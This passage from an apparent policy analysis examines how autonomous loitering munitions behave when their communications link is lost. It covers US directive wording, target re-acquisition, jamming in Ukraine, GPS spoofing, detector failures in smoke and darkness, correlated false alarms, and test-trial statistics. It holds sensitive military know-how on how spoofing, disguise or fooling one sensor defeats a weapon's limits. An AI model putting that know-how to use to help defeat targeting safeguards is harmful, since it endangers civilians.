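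The operator was also looking for people near the target. Without her, the threshold has to include the expected harm to bystanders. If that harm is 2 in the same units, the threshold from the earlier formula is (100 + 2)/(100 + 5), or 0.971, and the munition should not attack the truck scored at 0.97.

The scores may also be less accurate when the link is down. A munition tends to lose contact when it is low among buildings, where the camera has an awkward view, and an enemy who jams the link may also be trying to fool the camera. If only 90% of the objects that score 0.97 in these conditions are launchers, the expected loss from striking is 10, compared with 4.5 from holding fire.

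The two-choice calculation leaves out waiting too. Suppose the chance that the link returns before the truck leaves is q, and that the truck gets away if it doesn't. The expected cost of waiting is then:

q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 4.85

This is less than 3 whenever q is above about 0.43. If the link is more likely than not to return in time, as it may well be when only a building blocks the signal, the munition should wait even by the commander's own figures.

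### Keeping the threshold or ending permission

One alternative is to fix the threshold at 0.995 whether or not the link works. The munition would then hold fire on the truck scored at 0.97. If the link failed, the commander would lose the chance to strike doubtful targets that would otherwise have been referred, but the munition could not strike anything more on its own. If the threshold instead drops when the link is lost, an enemy who switches on a jammer also lowers the certainty required to strike any civilian vehicle in the area.

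With a threshold of 0.995, the munition would hold fire on 100 trucks like this one, sparing three civilian vehicles and letting 97 launchers go. That threshold treats one wrongful strike as equal to 199 missed targets, while the commander chose 20. He could justify the higher threshold by the loss of the operator's check for bystanders, since an expected harm to them of about 4.5 would raise it that far. But he can't easily show that the software meets that threshold in a particular city with its link down.

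The other option is to end the weapon's authority to strike when the link is lost, except perhaps against a target that a person has already chosen. This rules out other strikes even when the confidence score is very high, but a reviewer no longer has to trust a score and can instead check the munition's log to see whether it selected a target after the link broke. Ending the authority seems the better default for a city. A fixed threshold is more suitable for a weapon that was approved as autonomous and whose area and period of operation are tightly limited.

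Whatever a government decides the weapon should do when the link is lost, someone has to write it into the software as a separate rule. Otherwise, a program that only minimises expected loss will lower its confidence threshold for firing as soon as it can't refer the decision to a human. A tester can check for this by giving the software the same picture twice, once with the link and once without, and comparing what it does.

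### What the US directive requires

Older commentary on US policy often mentions a rule on lost communications in the first edition of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Developers had to design semi-autonomous weapons mounted on unmanned platforms so that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapons would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

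The 2023 edition, which cancelled the earlier one, doesn't include that sentence, but other provisions keep much of its effect. The directive requires a special review by senior officials if a semi-autonomous weapon has a mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone set to keep searching after a lost link has such a mode, so three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. The exemptions are mainly for defensive weapons that operators supervise.

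The old rule was only a condition for using the ordinary approval process, and senior officials could still approve a weapon that didn't meet it. Under both editions, then, the Pentagon could approve a drone that selected new targets without a link.

Still, the 2023 edition dropped a useful rule. The 2012 rule specified what a weapon must not do when the link was lost, and a tester could check it by cutting the link. The 2023 definitions depend on what the weapon is "intended" to do, so if a fault makes a semi-autonomous drone pick a new target after losing contact, the drone doesn't clearly change class. Under the directive, this would count as a failure, which developers must make sufficiently unlikely. Human Rights Watch's review of the 2023 edition objects that testing now has to provide only "sufficient confidence", where the old text said "ensure". Scharre also calls the new wording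 softer. Human Rights Watch also criticises the option to waive senior review in cases of urgent military need, and heavy jamming could easily look like such a case.

The 2023 edition also relaxed a safeguard that didn't depend on radio. Under the old text, a supervised autonomous weapon was exempt from senior review only if it was defending a base or vehicle with people present. Scharre explains that those people could shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new text allows people to supervise such a weapon over a network from somewhere else. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Both exemptions cover only attacks on equipment, not people, but if the network fails, there may be nobody near enough to switch the weapon off.

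Another clause covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing. The 2012 text used "seek" instead of "obtain", so a munition that requested input and received no reply could arguably have complied and continued the engagement. Under the new wording it must receive the input first, so if it has no link, it must end the engagement.

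This duty begins when the weapon can't stay within its limits, so losing contact doesn't trigger it alone. A munition that has lost its link but is still over the right district at the right time could keep attacking and comply with the clause. A commander can prevent this by making a working link one of the constraints in the order. The weapon must also detect when it has crossed a boundary, which is harder if its position signal is false.

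The directive's ethical principles for AI also support stopping, because they call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Nobody can deactivate a munition that no longer receives commands, so any weapon that keeps selecting targets has to detect its own misbehaviour. Software that has mistaken a lorry carrying drainpipes for a launcher is poorly equipped to detect the mistake.

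A legislator who wants the old lost-link rule back could ask for it in the update the White House ordered in June 2026, preferably extended to every weapon not approved to operate autonomously.

### A target lost from view and found again

Suppose the operator marks a truck-mounted launcher, the link breaks, and the truck drives behind a warehouse. Thirty seconds later, the software detects a similar truck two streets away, and the weapon dives at it. This raises the question of whether a person selected that target.

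One can reasonably argue that she did. Under the directive, tracking a target and homing in on it don't make a weapon autonomous. Even some missiles that lock on to a target only after launch count as semi-autonomous. The crew must use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are within the seeker's reach when it switches on. Finding a marked truck again after it has been briefly hidden behind a warehouse looks much the same.

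But the directive defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target" or a specific group of targets for engagement. If two similar trucks come out from behind the warehouse and the software decides which one to hit, it has selected a target under that definition.

The best way to decide is probably to ask how many other objects the software could have mistaken for the marked one. In the invented district, there are 3,000 other vehicles in 4 square kilometres. Suppose one in a hundred looks enough like the launcher to fool the software, which makes 7.5 look-alikes per square kilometre. The truck can move at up to 10 metres a second in any direction, so the area in which it might be grows with the square of the time since the software last saw it. If the software picks at random among the matching trucks in that area, including the right one, the odds are as follows:

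| Time out of view | Distance the truck could have gone | Average look-alikes within reach | Chance of picking the right truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50 m | 0.06 | 97% |
| 10 seconds | 100 m | 0.24 | 89% |
| 30 seconds | 300 m | 2.1 | 41% |

The chance drops below 99.5% after two seconds and below 95.2% after about six and a half. The truck's direction of travel and markings would help the software do better. The software will do worse if the real launcher has stopped under cover, because only the look-alikes will be visible.

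A high class score does not show which truck the operator marked, because the software may correctly give both trucks 0.97 for "launcher". If the weapon strikes a different launcher, it will have hit a lawful target, but no person will have looked at that target or checked the street for bystanders. Even if it finds the right truck, no person has judged the risk to people in the street where the truck is now, because the operator considered only people in the yard.

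A specification should therefore limit how long the target can be out of view and how far it can be from where the operator marked it. It should also require the munition to break off if more than one object matches. If these conditions are met, it is reasonable to treat the target the munition finds as the one she chose. Otherwise, the software is selecting a target, and any order that permits this should do so explicitly.

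### Jamming and terminal guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows why armed forces want weapons that can finish an attack without a link. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by its video. The signal is often weakest near the target, where the drone is low, far from the pilot and close to enemy jammers. If the pilot marks the target while the video still works, terminal guidance can finish the attack, so jamming over the last stretch no longer protects the target. Automatic target recognition, which CSIS describes as routine in Ukraine, makes this possible.

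Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that by June 2026, AI-guided drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevented direct control. That could describe a drone that keeps homing in on a truck its pilot marked, or one that loses its pilot and then looks for a truck. Only the second kind selects its own target. CSIS has published contradictory statements about whether anyone has fielded that kind, and an investigator shouldn't assume that "AI-guided" means either.

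Hit rates are the usual evidence that terminal guidance works, but no independently checked figures for the drones in Ukraine seem to be public. Developers have an incentive to exaggerate hit rates to sell drones, and defence ministries have an incentive to do so to justify their budgets and discourage the enemy. Even an honestly reported hit rate can mislead, depending on what it counts.

Suppose a unit launches 100 drones without terminal guidance, and 20 hit their targets. It then launches 100 with terminal guidance. The pilots mark a target with 60 of them, and 45 of those hit (all figures are invented). The developer can truthfully advertise a hit rate of 75% by counting only the 60 drones that marked a target, but the rate for all 100 launched is 45%. Comparing 75% with the earlier 20% makes the improvement look nearly fourfold, when the unit gets a little over twice as many hits from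 the same number of drones.

That would still be a large gain, which explains the demand. But a hit means only that the drone struck the object the pilot marked, and terminal guidance makes that more likely whether or not the pilot chose correctly. If pilots mark a civilian vehicle one time in nine, the unguided drones will hit about two civilian vehicles and the guided ones five. A hit rate from open country is also a poor guide to the hit rate in a city, where more vehicles can pass between the drone and its target.

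### Whether to continue or withdraw

Those who want weapons to continue without a link mainly argue that it is necessary. If a munition always turns back when it loses its link, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, and the launcher it was sent to destroy will fire again. Some also expect the enemy to show no such restraint. Semafor reports that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One of them told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The revised US targeting doctrine also cites adversaries' progress in AI as a reason US forces may need completely autonomous systems, according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

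Supporters can also point out that commanders already use weapons they can't recall, such as an artillery shell or, in Horowitz's example, a missile in flight. The Pentagon's directive doesn't require zero risk either. Its definition of failure specifies that minimising failures doesn't mean "never engaging targets".

Human Rights Watch objects to that phrase, replying that never engaging may be the right outcome for a weapon that operates without meaningful human control or that targets people. On this view, a lost link removes the human control that made the attack acceptable, and the target's military value can't make up for that loss. Some people in the armed forces are cautious for a more practical reason. According to Semafor, a top special operations officer has warned troops to make sure that AI uses force "only where we intend it". Devitt's argument about drones left with only their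 own sensors also supports caution.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the strongest military arguments are for letting a munition finish an attack that a person has already approved. Shells and most missiles do this, as does terminal guidance after a pilot has marked a truck. Jamming in the last seconds then can't save a targeted launcher, and an operator has looked at the target and its surroundings shortly before. The comparison with a shell is much weaker for a munition that searches a district for half an hour, because a gunner knows roughly where a shell will land.

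The argument about adversaries is even weaker. Armed forces may need weapons that jamming can't easily defeat, but commanders must still verify targets even if the enemy ignores the law. Withdrawing also doesn't mean losing every target, since some links will return in time and a crew may find the same launcher again the next day.

In a city, a munition that loses its link should by default finish an attack only if a person chose the target recently and the software has kept it in view. Otherwise it should wait briefly for the link and then return or abort. This will sometimes let a launcher escape and fire on people whom the commander has a duty to protect. A commander who expects jamming so heavy that he can't accept that risk should seek approval for an autonomous weapon before the operation, with its own threshold, area and period. He shouldn't launch a semi-autonomous weapon and let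 jamming turn it into an autonomous one.

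## Checking that limits hold under spoofing and changing conditions

An order for an autonomous weapon can limit where it may strike, for how long, which targets it may hit and how many times. These limits work only if the weapon's position reading, clock, target recognition and strike count, respectively, are correct. If its position reading is wrong, the weapon can strike outside the permitted area while its log shows that it stayed inside.

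### What each limit depends on

The ICRC has proposed legal limits on how long, over what area and at what scale autonomous weapons may be used, according to Trumbull's article for the Lieber Institute. But *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), a report by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, describes recent growth in how long and how widely these weapons can operate, how many types of target they can identify and how many can work together.

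| Limit | What the munition needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Its true position | A false or reflected signal shifts the position it calculates |
| Duration | A correct clock | A false signal resets the clock, or a restart begins the period again |
| Target type | Reliable recognition | Smoke, darkness, a disguise or a new vehicle type changes what the camera shows |
| Number of strikes | A count shared by all the munitions | Munitions that have lost contact can't add up their strikes |

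Duration is the easiest limit to secure, because an ordinary quartz clock started at launch drifts by only a second or two a day, and the battery ends the flight in any case. If a munition gets the time from satellite-navigation signals instead, a false signal could lengthen the permitted period. A reviewer should check that the onboard clock times the permission and that a restart doesn't grant another forty minutes.

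The number of strikes is hard to limit when munitions lose communications. A loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, so a cap has to apply to a group, and a munition without a link can't track how many of the others have already struck. The only dependable cap is then the number in the air. A commander who has twelve munitions and wants no more than two strikes before someone checks the results should launch two and keep the other ten on the ground.

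### Permission that ages

Suppose an operator sees that a street is empty and permits a strike there, and people enter the street at random, twice an hour on average. The probability that nobody has entered after t hours is exp(−2t), which is 0.94 after 2 minutes and 0.61 after 15. In the invented example, the operator had checked the yard 30 seconds before impact, while the commander had activated the munition 30 minutes before it dived. At this rate, the probability that the yard was still empty would be 0.98 for the operator and 0.37 for the commander.

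The result depends heavily on how busy the street is:

| People entering per hour | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.01 | almost 0 |

An observation of the busiest street is less useful after 2 minutes than an observation of a street with a median level of activity after 15 minutes, so a single expiry time for observations across a whole city is hard to justify.

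The formula is too pessimistic because it ignores people leaving. If each person stays ten minutes on average, the middle street is empty after 15 minutes with probability 0.77. The formula can also be too optimistic, because people in a city often arrive together, as they do at the end of a shift. An explosion brings neighbours and ambulance crews into the street, so permission for a second strike in the same place should lapse as soon as the first one lands.

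Information about a target can also go out of date. Trumbull points out that a bridge or a phone mast can stop being a lawful target before the weapon strikes, if the enemy no longer uses it. A tank remains military, but it can move. He imagines a weapon that searches 100 square miles for tanks for 24 hours. It might hit a tank in an open field or one driving through a town, and the commander can't know which. The search area is about 65 times the size of the invented district, and the search period is 36 times as long as the one used there.

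The natural remedy is to make permission expire unless a person renews it. On the middle street, a two-minute limit keeps the chance that the street is still empty at 0.94 or higher. But each renewal requires the operator's attention. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, she can renew at most six munitions every two minutes. With 12 munitions, as in the earlier example, she needs four minutes, by which time the chance has dropped to 0.88. A unit under pressure will be tempted to let her renew with a single button, which resets the timer without anyone having checked.

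Renewing permission also requires a communications link, so an enemy who jams the link can make the permission expire and may save the launcher from attack. Letting permission expire when the link is lost is still the right default for a semi-autonomous weapon in a city. If an autonomous weapon is approved to work without a link, nobody can renew its permission while it is cut off, so the initial period has to be short enough to account for how quickly conditions change in the streets below.

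### Smoke, night and unfamiliar streets

A munition could instead check for people itself just before it strikes. How much this helps depends on the light and the air.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, tested three detectors on pictures of people taken by drones for search and rescue. They set each detector's threshold on clear pictures and kept it fixed, as a unit in the field would. They then added simulated smoke, dust, glare, darkness and other effects at three strengths. On clear pictures, the detectors found between 75% and 89% of the people. In the thickest smoke they found 15% to 41%, and in the thickest dust 5% to 16%. None of them found anyone at the strongest level of darkness, which the paper compares to dim dusk rather than full darkness.

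In the ageing example, there is a 39% chance that someone has entered the street by fifteen minutes after the last look. The calculation here assumes that it is one person, who is still there. The best detector on the closer-range pictures finds 89% of people in clear air, so the munition strikes with an undetected person in the street about 4% of the time. This rises to 24% in thick smoke and 39% at dusk, the same as with no detector.

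Two high-school students wrote the paper and most of its effects are synthetic, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But they also ran one detector on 300 real night-time drone pictures, mostly of lit city streets, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. The unfamiliar scenes probably caused some of that failure, but nobody ran the same test on daytime pictures of the same places, so their effect can't be separated from that of the dark. A reviewer doesn't need to separate them, since a munition over a city at night would face both.

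These failures are also hard for an operator to notice. The detectors mostly missed people altogether and seldom drew a box in the wrong place. When a detector misses everyone on a crowded street, it draws no boxes, just as it would for an empty street, so an operator watching the feed has no box to correct.

The obvious repairs all have drawbacks. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained the detector on darkened pictures, after which it found 4 of the 759 people. Lowering the threshold at night lets a detector find more but causes false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a threshold set on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects missed 28% to 36% at night. Resetting it for night brought the misses back within 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per picture. With a detector like that, a munition that held fire whenever it detected a person would never strike, so the commander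 would have no reason to launch it after dark.

A heat sensor doesn't depend on daylight and is probably the best of these options, but it also makes errors. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for people. If a weapon flies at night as a precaution, as Trumbull suggests, tests should already have shown that it can find people in the dark.

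It would help if the munition could detect when its pictures were too poor to use. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the accuracy of four detectors fell steadily as most kinds of distortion grew stronger, which suggests that a designer could set a cut-off for picture quality. But a simple measure of quality may not be enough. In the drone pictures, smoke and dust reduced contrast by almost the same amount, yet one detector found 39% of people in the smoke and only 6% in the dust. Darkness is easier to detect, because a light meter on the munition can measure it directly.

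Changed surroundings can matter as much as bad visibility. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart in radar pictures. It was right 96.8% of the time in the two plain settings where it had trained, but 22.8% of the time in three more cluttered settings, and 22.2% in the urban one. To find out why, Shaya ran a separate test that used the same places for training and testing. With the vehicles blanked out, a network that saw only the background still named the right type 63% of the time, when guessing would give 2.5%. The first network had largely learned the ground around each vehicle. Showing the network only the vehicle raised accuracy in the new settings to only 30.8%.

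The experiment used radar rather than video, and telling 40 models apart is harder than telling a launcher from a lorry. It is still a warning about cities under bombardment, where rubble changes the background in every picture of a street even if nobody is trying to deceive the weapon. A test on the intact street may be a poor guide to how the weapon performs there a week later.

Shaya also left gaps in the training pictures. When the network had no pictures of any type from within 45 degrees of the test angle, it recognised about 22% of the vehicles. When it had pictures from the test angle for all but a few types, it recognised only 9% of those few and mostly labelled them as types it had been trained on from that angle. If this carries over to weapons, a developer who adds steep-angle pictures of launchers but not of local lorries could make the software more likely to mislabel a lorry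 as a launcher.

The same weakness affects a munition that has to find a marked truck again after losing sight of it. *Generalization Limits in Vehicle Re-Identification* (2026) trained networks to recognise the same vehicle in different pictures, using saloons, vans and similar vehicles. The networks struggled when tested on types left out of the training, including trucks, buses and pick-ups.

An enemy can cause similar changes on purpose. Altering an object's appearance can push a launcher's score below the threshold, so that the munition ignores it, or push a civilian object's score above the threshold, so that the munition attacks it. According to Popular Science, researchers once got recognition software to mistake an apple for an iPod. The deception can't be detected from the score, because the score measures how well the object matches the target profile, and that match has really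 changed. Over time, if launchers start to look like delivery lorries, commanders will want a wider target profile, which real delivery lorries will then fit.

### False alarms that add up

A rare mistake becomes likely if the software gets enough chances to make it. Suppose each look at a civilian vehicle has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, meaning a score above the threshold, and the looks are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in n looks is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 1% after 10 looks, 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. A munition that took one look at each of the 3,000 civilian vehicles in the invented district would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm.

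Real looks are seldom independent. A camera that takes ten pictures of the same parked lorry from the same side will tend to get all ten right or all ten wrong. If 1,000 looks are ten looks at each of 100 vehicles, and the ten always agree, the chance of any false alarm drops from 63% to 10%. The average number of false alarms is still one per 1,000 looks, because when they occur they come ten at a time.

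This undermines the common precaution of striking only after several looks agree. If the looks are independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row is one in a billion. If a mistake on one look has a 90% chance of recurring on the next, the chance is about one in 1,200, hardly better than the one in 1,000 for a single look. Looking again from another side or after the light has changed would work better, but the software must have been trained on the new angle. In Shaya's radar tests, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

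Errors on different vehicles can also be correlated, because the vehicles are seen in the same weather. Suppose the false-alarm rate per look is 0.01% on nine flights in ten and 0.91% on the tenth, when smoke covers the district. The average is still 0.1%. Over 1,000 looks, a clear flight has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, while a smoky flight is almost certain to have one. The chance across all flights is 19%, compared with 63% if every look had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm. But smoky flights produce 91% of the false alarms, so a commander could prevent that share by grounding the munitions in smoke, which would cancel one flight in ten. The commander can't see this option if the supplier reports only the average rate.

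Another safeguard is to hold fire unless two different sensors agree. If a camera and a heat sensor each give a false alarm on 0.1% of looks, independently, both do so on one look in a million. The chance of at least one false alarm over 1,000 looks then falls from 63% with one sensor to 0.1% with both. But if whatever fools the camera also fools the heat sensor 80% of the time, the chance is 55%, so adding the second sensor helps very little. Requiring agreement also means missing more targets. If each sensor independently detects 90% of launchers, both detect only 81%. An enemy can also protect a launcher by fooling just one of the two sensors.

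For bystanders, the rule should be reversed, so that the munition holds fire if either sensor detects a person. The danger here is overlooking someone, which would happen more often if both sensors had to agree. This rule would also stop some attacks needlessly. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's test, strong glare off water raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655 across 862 pictures, and each false alarm could have stopped an attack.

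A cap on strikes limits how often the same mistake can recur before someone finds out, but it doesn't make the first mistake less likely. If the commander launches 12 munitions on the smoky day, most of them may hit the wrong target. If the commander launches two and waits for another sensor to show what they struck, the worst result is two wrongful strikes. But if there are three launchers in the district, at least one survives the first two munitions and has time to fire or drive away.

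### Failures that come together

Jamming drowns out a signal, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. Spoofing is more dangerous for a limit on area, because a munition that loses its satellite signal can detect the loss and stop, but one that accepts a false signal continues to operate normally.

Suppose the permitted district is a square two kilometres on each side, and a false signal makes the munition calculate its position as 300 metres west of its true position. The munition then patrols an area 300 metres too far east. About 15% of that area, or 0.6 square kilometres, lies outside the permitted district, and the munition will attack anything there that fits its profile. Smaller errors can defeat small protected zones. Trumbull would keep a zone of 500 feet (about 150 metres) around schools, and any position error larger than that can leave the school itself outside the zone meant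 to protect it.

A designer can allow for ordinary errors with a margin. Pulling each side of the district in by 200 metres leaves 64% of the area, and adding 200 metres to the radius around a school makes the zone more than five times as large. But no practical margin covers a false signal, which can shift the calculated position by any distance. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, tracks interference using a grade that aircraft broadcast for the quality of their position. The best grade means an uncertainty within 7.5 metres, and the worst means one of more than 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres). The grade may still be good when the receiver has accepted a false signal.

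Interference is common enough for a reviewer to plan for it. Reports of jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing rose by 193%, according to figures from IATA, the airlines' trade association, in Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. Rediff's *GPS Interference* gives IATA's estimate for 2025 as 59 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights. A Polish team aboard a research ship also measured interference at sea in 2025. Satellite positioning was unavailable off Gdańsk about 17% of the time in late June and July, according to The Maritime Executive's *Study* (2025), and some ships that received false signals appeared on tracking maps on land.

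On 9 November 2026, GPS interference over the North Sea affected about fifty aircraft for some twenty minutes, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). Ta Nea's *Ρωσικό πολεμικό πλοίο ύποπτο για παρεμβολές GPS σε 140 επιβατικές πτήσεις* (2026) gave a wider count of about 140. A Russian convoy was nearby, but nobody has established the source of the interference. All the aircraft landed safely because airliners have backup navigation and pilots can ask air traffic control for help, which is not possible for a munition that has lost its communications link.

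These rates don't apply directly to a small drone flying between buildings. Aircraft at altitude pick up interference from very far away, while a munition over a battle may be much closer to the transmitter. The measurements are more useful for showing how failures are connected.

Suppose a munition loses its link on 10% of flights and has a position error on 10%. If the two are independent, both happen on 1% of flights. If interference causes 80% of link losses to coincide with a position error, both happen on 8%. A safety case that multiplies the separate rates would then understate the rate of combined failure by a factor of eight. The mistake is easy to miss because the share of flights with at least one failure is lower than it would be if the failures were independent, at 12% instead of 19%.

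A spoofed position and a lost link are much worse together than either is alone. If the position is spoofed but the link works, the operator may recognise the wrong street on her screen and call off the attack. If the link is lost but the position is correct, the munition stays within its district. With both failures, the munition can strike outside the district and nobody can stop it.

There is evidence that such failures occur together. In the Baltic measurements, different kinds of interference switched on and off at the same moments, and the researchers concluded that one coordinated network was responsible. A false position can even cause the loss of a link. During protests in Iran in January 2026, Starlink satellite-internet terminals that received false positions lost 30% to 80% of their data packets, according to Inside GNSS, a trade magazine. Users restored the connection by switching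 to position estimates from Starlink's own system.

The Iranian case also supports using independent position checks. The munition compares its satellite position with one from another source and stops if the two differ. In the example, a check that caught nine in ten position errors would cut the share of flights with both a lost link and an undetected position error from 8% to 0.8%.

A check on satellite navigation has to be independent of the signals it is checking. In its advice on aircraft, RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, mentions comparing navigation sources and using several satellite systems. Comparing satellite systems would have been little use off Gdańsk, where the interference affected several of them at once. Motion sensors need no outside signal, but their errors grow with time. A camera can compare the ground with a stored map, except at night, in smoke or where shelling has changed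 the streets. All three conditions can occur in a battle at the same time as jamming.

The position check can also give false warnings. If it wrongly reports a difference on 5% of the flights whose position is correct, it needlessly ends another 4.5% of all flights. On the 8% of flights where both the position and the link fail, expiring permission offers protection with fewer drawbacks, because a lost link also stops renewal. With a two-minute limit, the munition can be dangerous in the wrong place for at most two minutes. The position check matters more for an autonomous weapon that works without renewal, and for flights where the link works but the operator doesn't know the district well enough to notice the wrong street.

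### Failures that no test has shown

These calculations cover only failures that someone has thought of. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that autonomous systems will also have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Such systems need data that are complete, accurate, relevant and similar to the data used to develop them, and battlefields rarely supply this. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects weapons with AI to share the reliability problems of self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and faults that stay hidden until conditions expose them.

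A mistake that shows up in testing is less dangerous, because soldiers can watch for it. In a 2020 demonstration video, a military sensor company's software, which was supposed to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, marked a tree and a man walking through a car park as identical targets, according to Popular Science. Anyone who saw that would know to distrust the software around trees. If a mistake never appeared in testing, as might happen with the radiators, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the weapon until after the strike. Holland Michel also describes a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports an area as almost free of civilians. Troops acting on the report might have no time to check it.

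A particular mistake may be "impossible to anticipate," but the conditions that cause it are much easier to foresee. Darkness and smoke from burning buildings are predictable, and two students with one consumer graphics card measured how both affect a detector. A supplier who never tested a weapon in the dark can't call its failure there unforeseeable.

The most useful safeguards against truly unforeseeable mistakes are those that work even when nobody knows the cause. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system could do before a person can correct it, which depends on the task, the surroundings and the delay before someone steps in. Permissions that expire quickly shorten that delay, and launching fewer weapons at a time reduces the number of strikes during it, whatever has gone wrong. Position checks and a second sensor help only if the fault makes two readings disagree.

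A limit on target type is the least dependable protection against unknown faults, because it relies on the same recognition that may have failed. Holland Michel argues that a weapon with incomplete data about a building could attack the people inside it even under the popular proposal to let autonomous weapons attack only machines. A commander who has little evidence of how the software performs in a particular city should therefore launch fewer munitions for a shorter time, rather than try to compensate with a narrower target profile, and accept that some of the launchers will get away.

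## Testing and approving a weapon before use

Most of the evidence about how a weapon performs in a city has to come from tests done before anyone uses it there. In the United States, an autonomous weapon needs a legal review, testing and, unless it is exempt, the approval of senior officials. It may have to go through these steps again if its software later changes. Testing is the hardest step to do well, because it takes thousands of trials to rule out a mistake that happens once in a thousand times.

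### Legal review

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article doesn't say who should do this or how, and states don't have to publish the results.

The United States is not a party, but its own policy requires much the same. The Department of Defense directive requires lawyers to complete a preliminary review before a weapon's formal development and a full review before it is fielded, or made available for operational use. They must consider all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war. They must also review modifications to existing weapons.

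One rule the lawyers apply prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. A rifle passes this test wherever a soldier uses it. The munition over the invented district might pass at a front line, where half the vehicles are military, but fail in a city, where almost none are. Approval of the munition is therefore of little use unless the lawyers state the places, conditions, confidence threshold and software version it covers.

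Lawyers doing the preliminary review have few test results, so they can assess only the plan, including the target profile and what the weapon will do if it loses its communications link. For the full review, they need error rates for each condition in which commanders will use the weapon, not just the supplier's overall accuracy figure.

### How many trials are enough

Verification checks that a weapon matches its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the job. A munition that fires at a confidence score of 0.95, as specified, passes verification. It may still fail validation, because in a city that threshold can let it attack flatbeds carrying drainpipes. The directive also requires developmental tests, in which engineers look for faults while they can still change the design, and operational tests under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.

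These tests must give "sufficient confidence", but the directive doesn't define that numerically. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. No such threshold for autonomous weapons seems to be public.

Suppose a government allows the munition to mistake at most 0.1% of civilian vehicles for launchers. Testers show it n civilian vehicles, and it makes no mistakes.

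1. If the real error rate were 0.1%, the chance of no mistakes in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ.
2. For 95% confidence, this chance must be 5% or less, so that a weapon at the limit passes at most one time in 20.
3. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,995 trials.

The number of error-free trials needed to rule out a given error rate is roughly 3 divided by that rate. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 trials, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000.

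The 3,000 trials cover only the conditions in which they took place. Day or night, clear air or smoke, and intact or damaged streets make eight combinations. Testing each with 3,000 trials requires 24,000 in total, which takes 96 weeks at 50 per working day. If testers spread 3,000 trials evenly over the eight conditions, each gets 375, and an error-free result shows only that the error rate in each is below 0.8%. Even 24,000 trials give 95% confidence only for each condition separately. For the same confidence about all eight at once, testers would need about 5,070 trials in each, or 40,600 in total.

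A test that allows no mistakes is also hard on good weapons. This table shows how many trials testers need if they allow some mistakes and still want 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%:

| Mistakes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the real error rate is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,550 | 57% |

A weapon with half the permitted error rate fails the error-free test 78% of the time, and its supplier will be tempted to adjust the software slightly and try again. But a weapon whose real error rate stays at 0.1% through ten attempts has a 40% chance of passing at least once. Testers should choose a row of the table before they start, and a reviewer should ask how many versions were tested before one passed.

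The trials also have to be independent. If the software always treats the same lorry the same way, 3,000 photographs of 100 lorries count as only 100 trials, and a test with no errors shows only that the error rate is below 3%.

Even a real rate of 0.1% may be too high. In the invented district, with 3 launchers and 3,000 other vehicles, a munition with that rate would wrongly flag an average of three civilian vehicles per sweep. If it also found all three launchers, half its flags would be wrong. To cut this to one wrongful flag in 20 sweeps, the rate would have to be 1 in 60,000, and showing that would take about 180,000 error-free trials, which no test range is likely to run. A commander can get the same result by confining the munition to a few streets with 50 civilian vehicles, where a rate of 0.1% also means one wrongful flag in 20 sweeps.

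Exposing a bad weapon takes far fewer trials. If the software mistakes one lorry in ten for a launcher, it has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 30 trials. Testers should therefore begin with short tests in the worst conditions, such as smoke and darkness, before starting the full two-year programme.

### What simulation can replace

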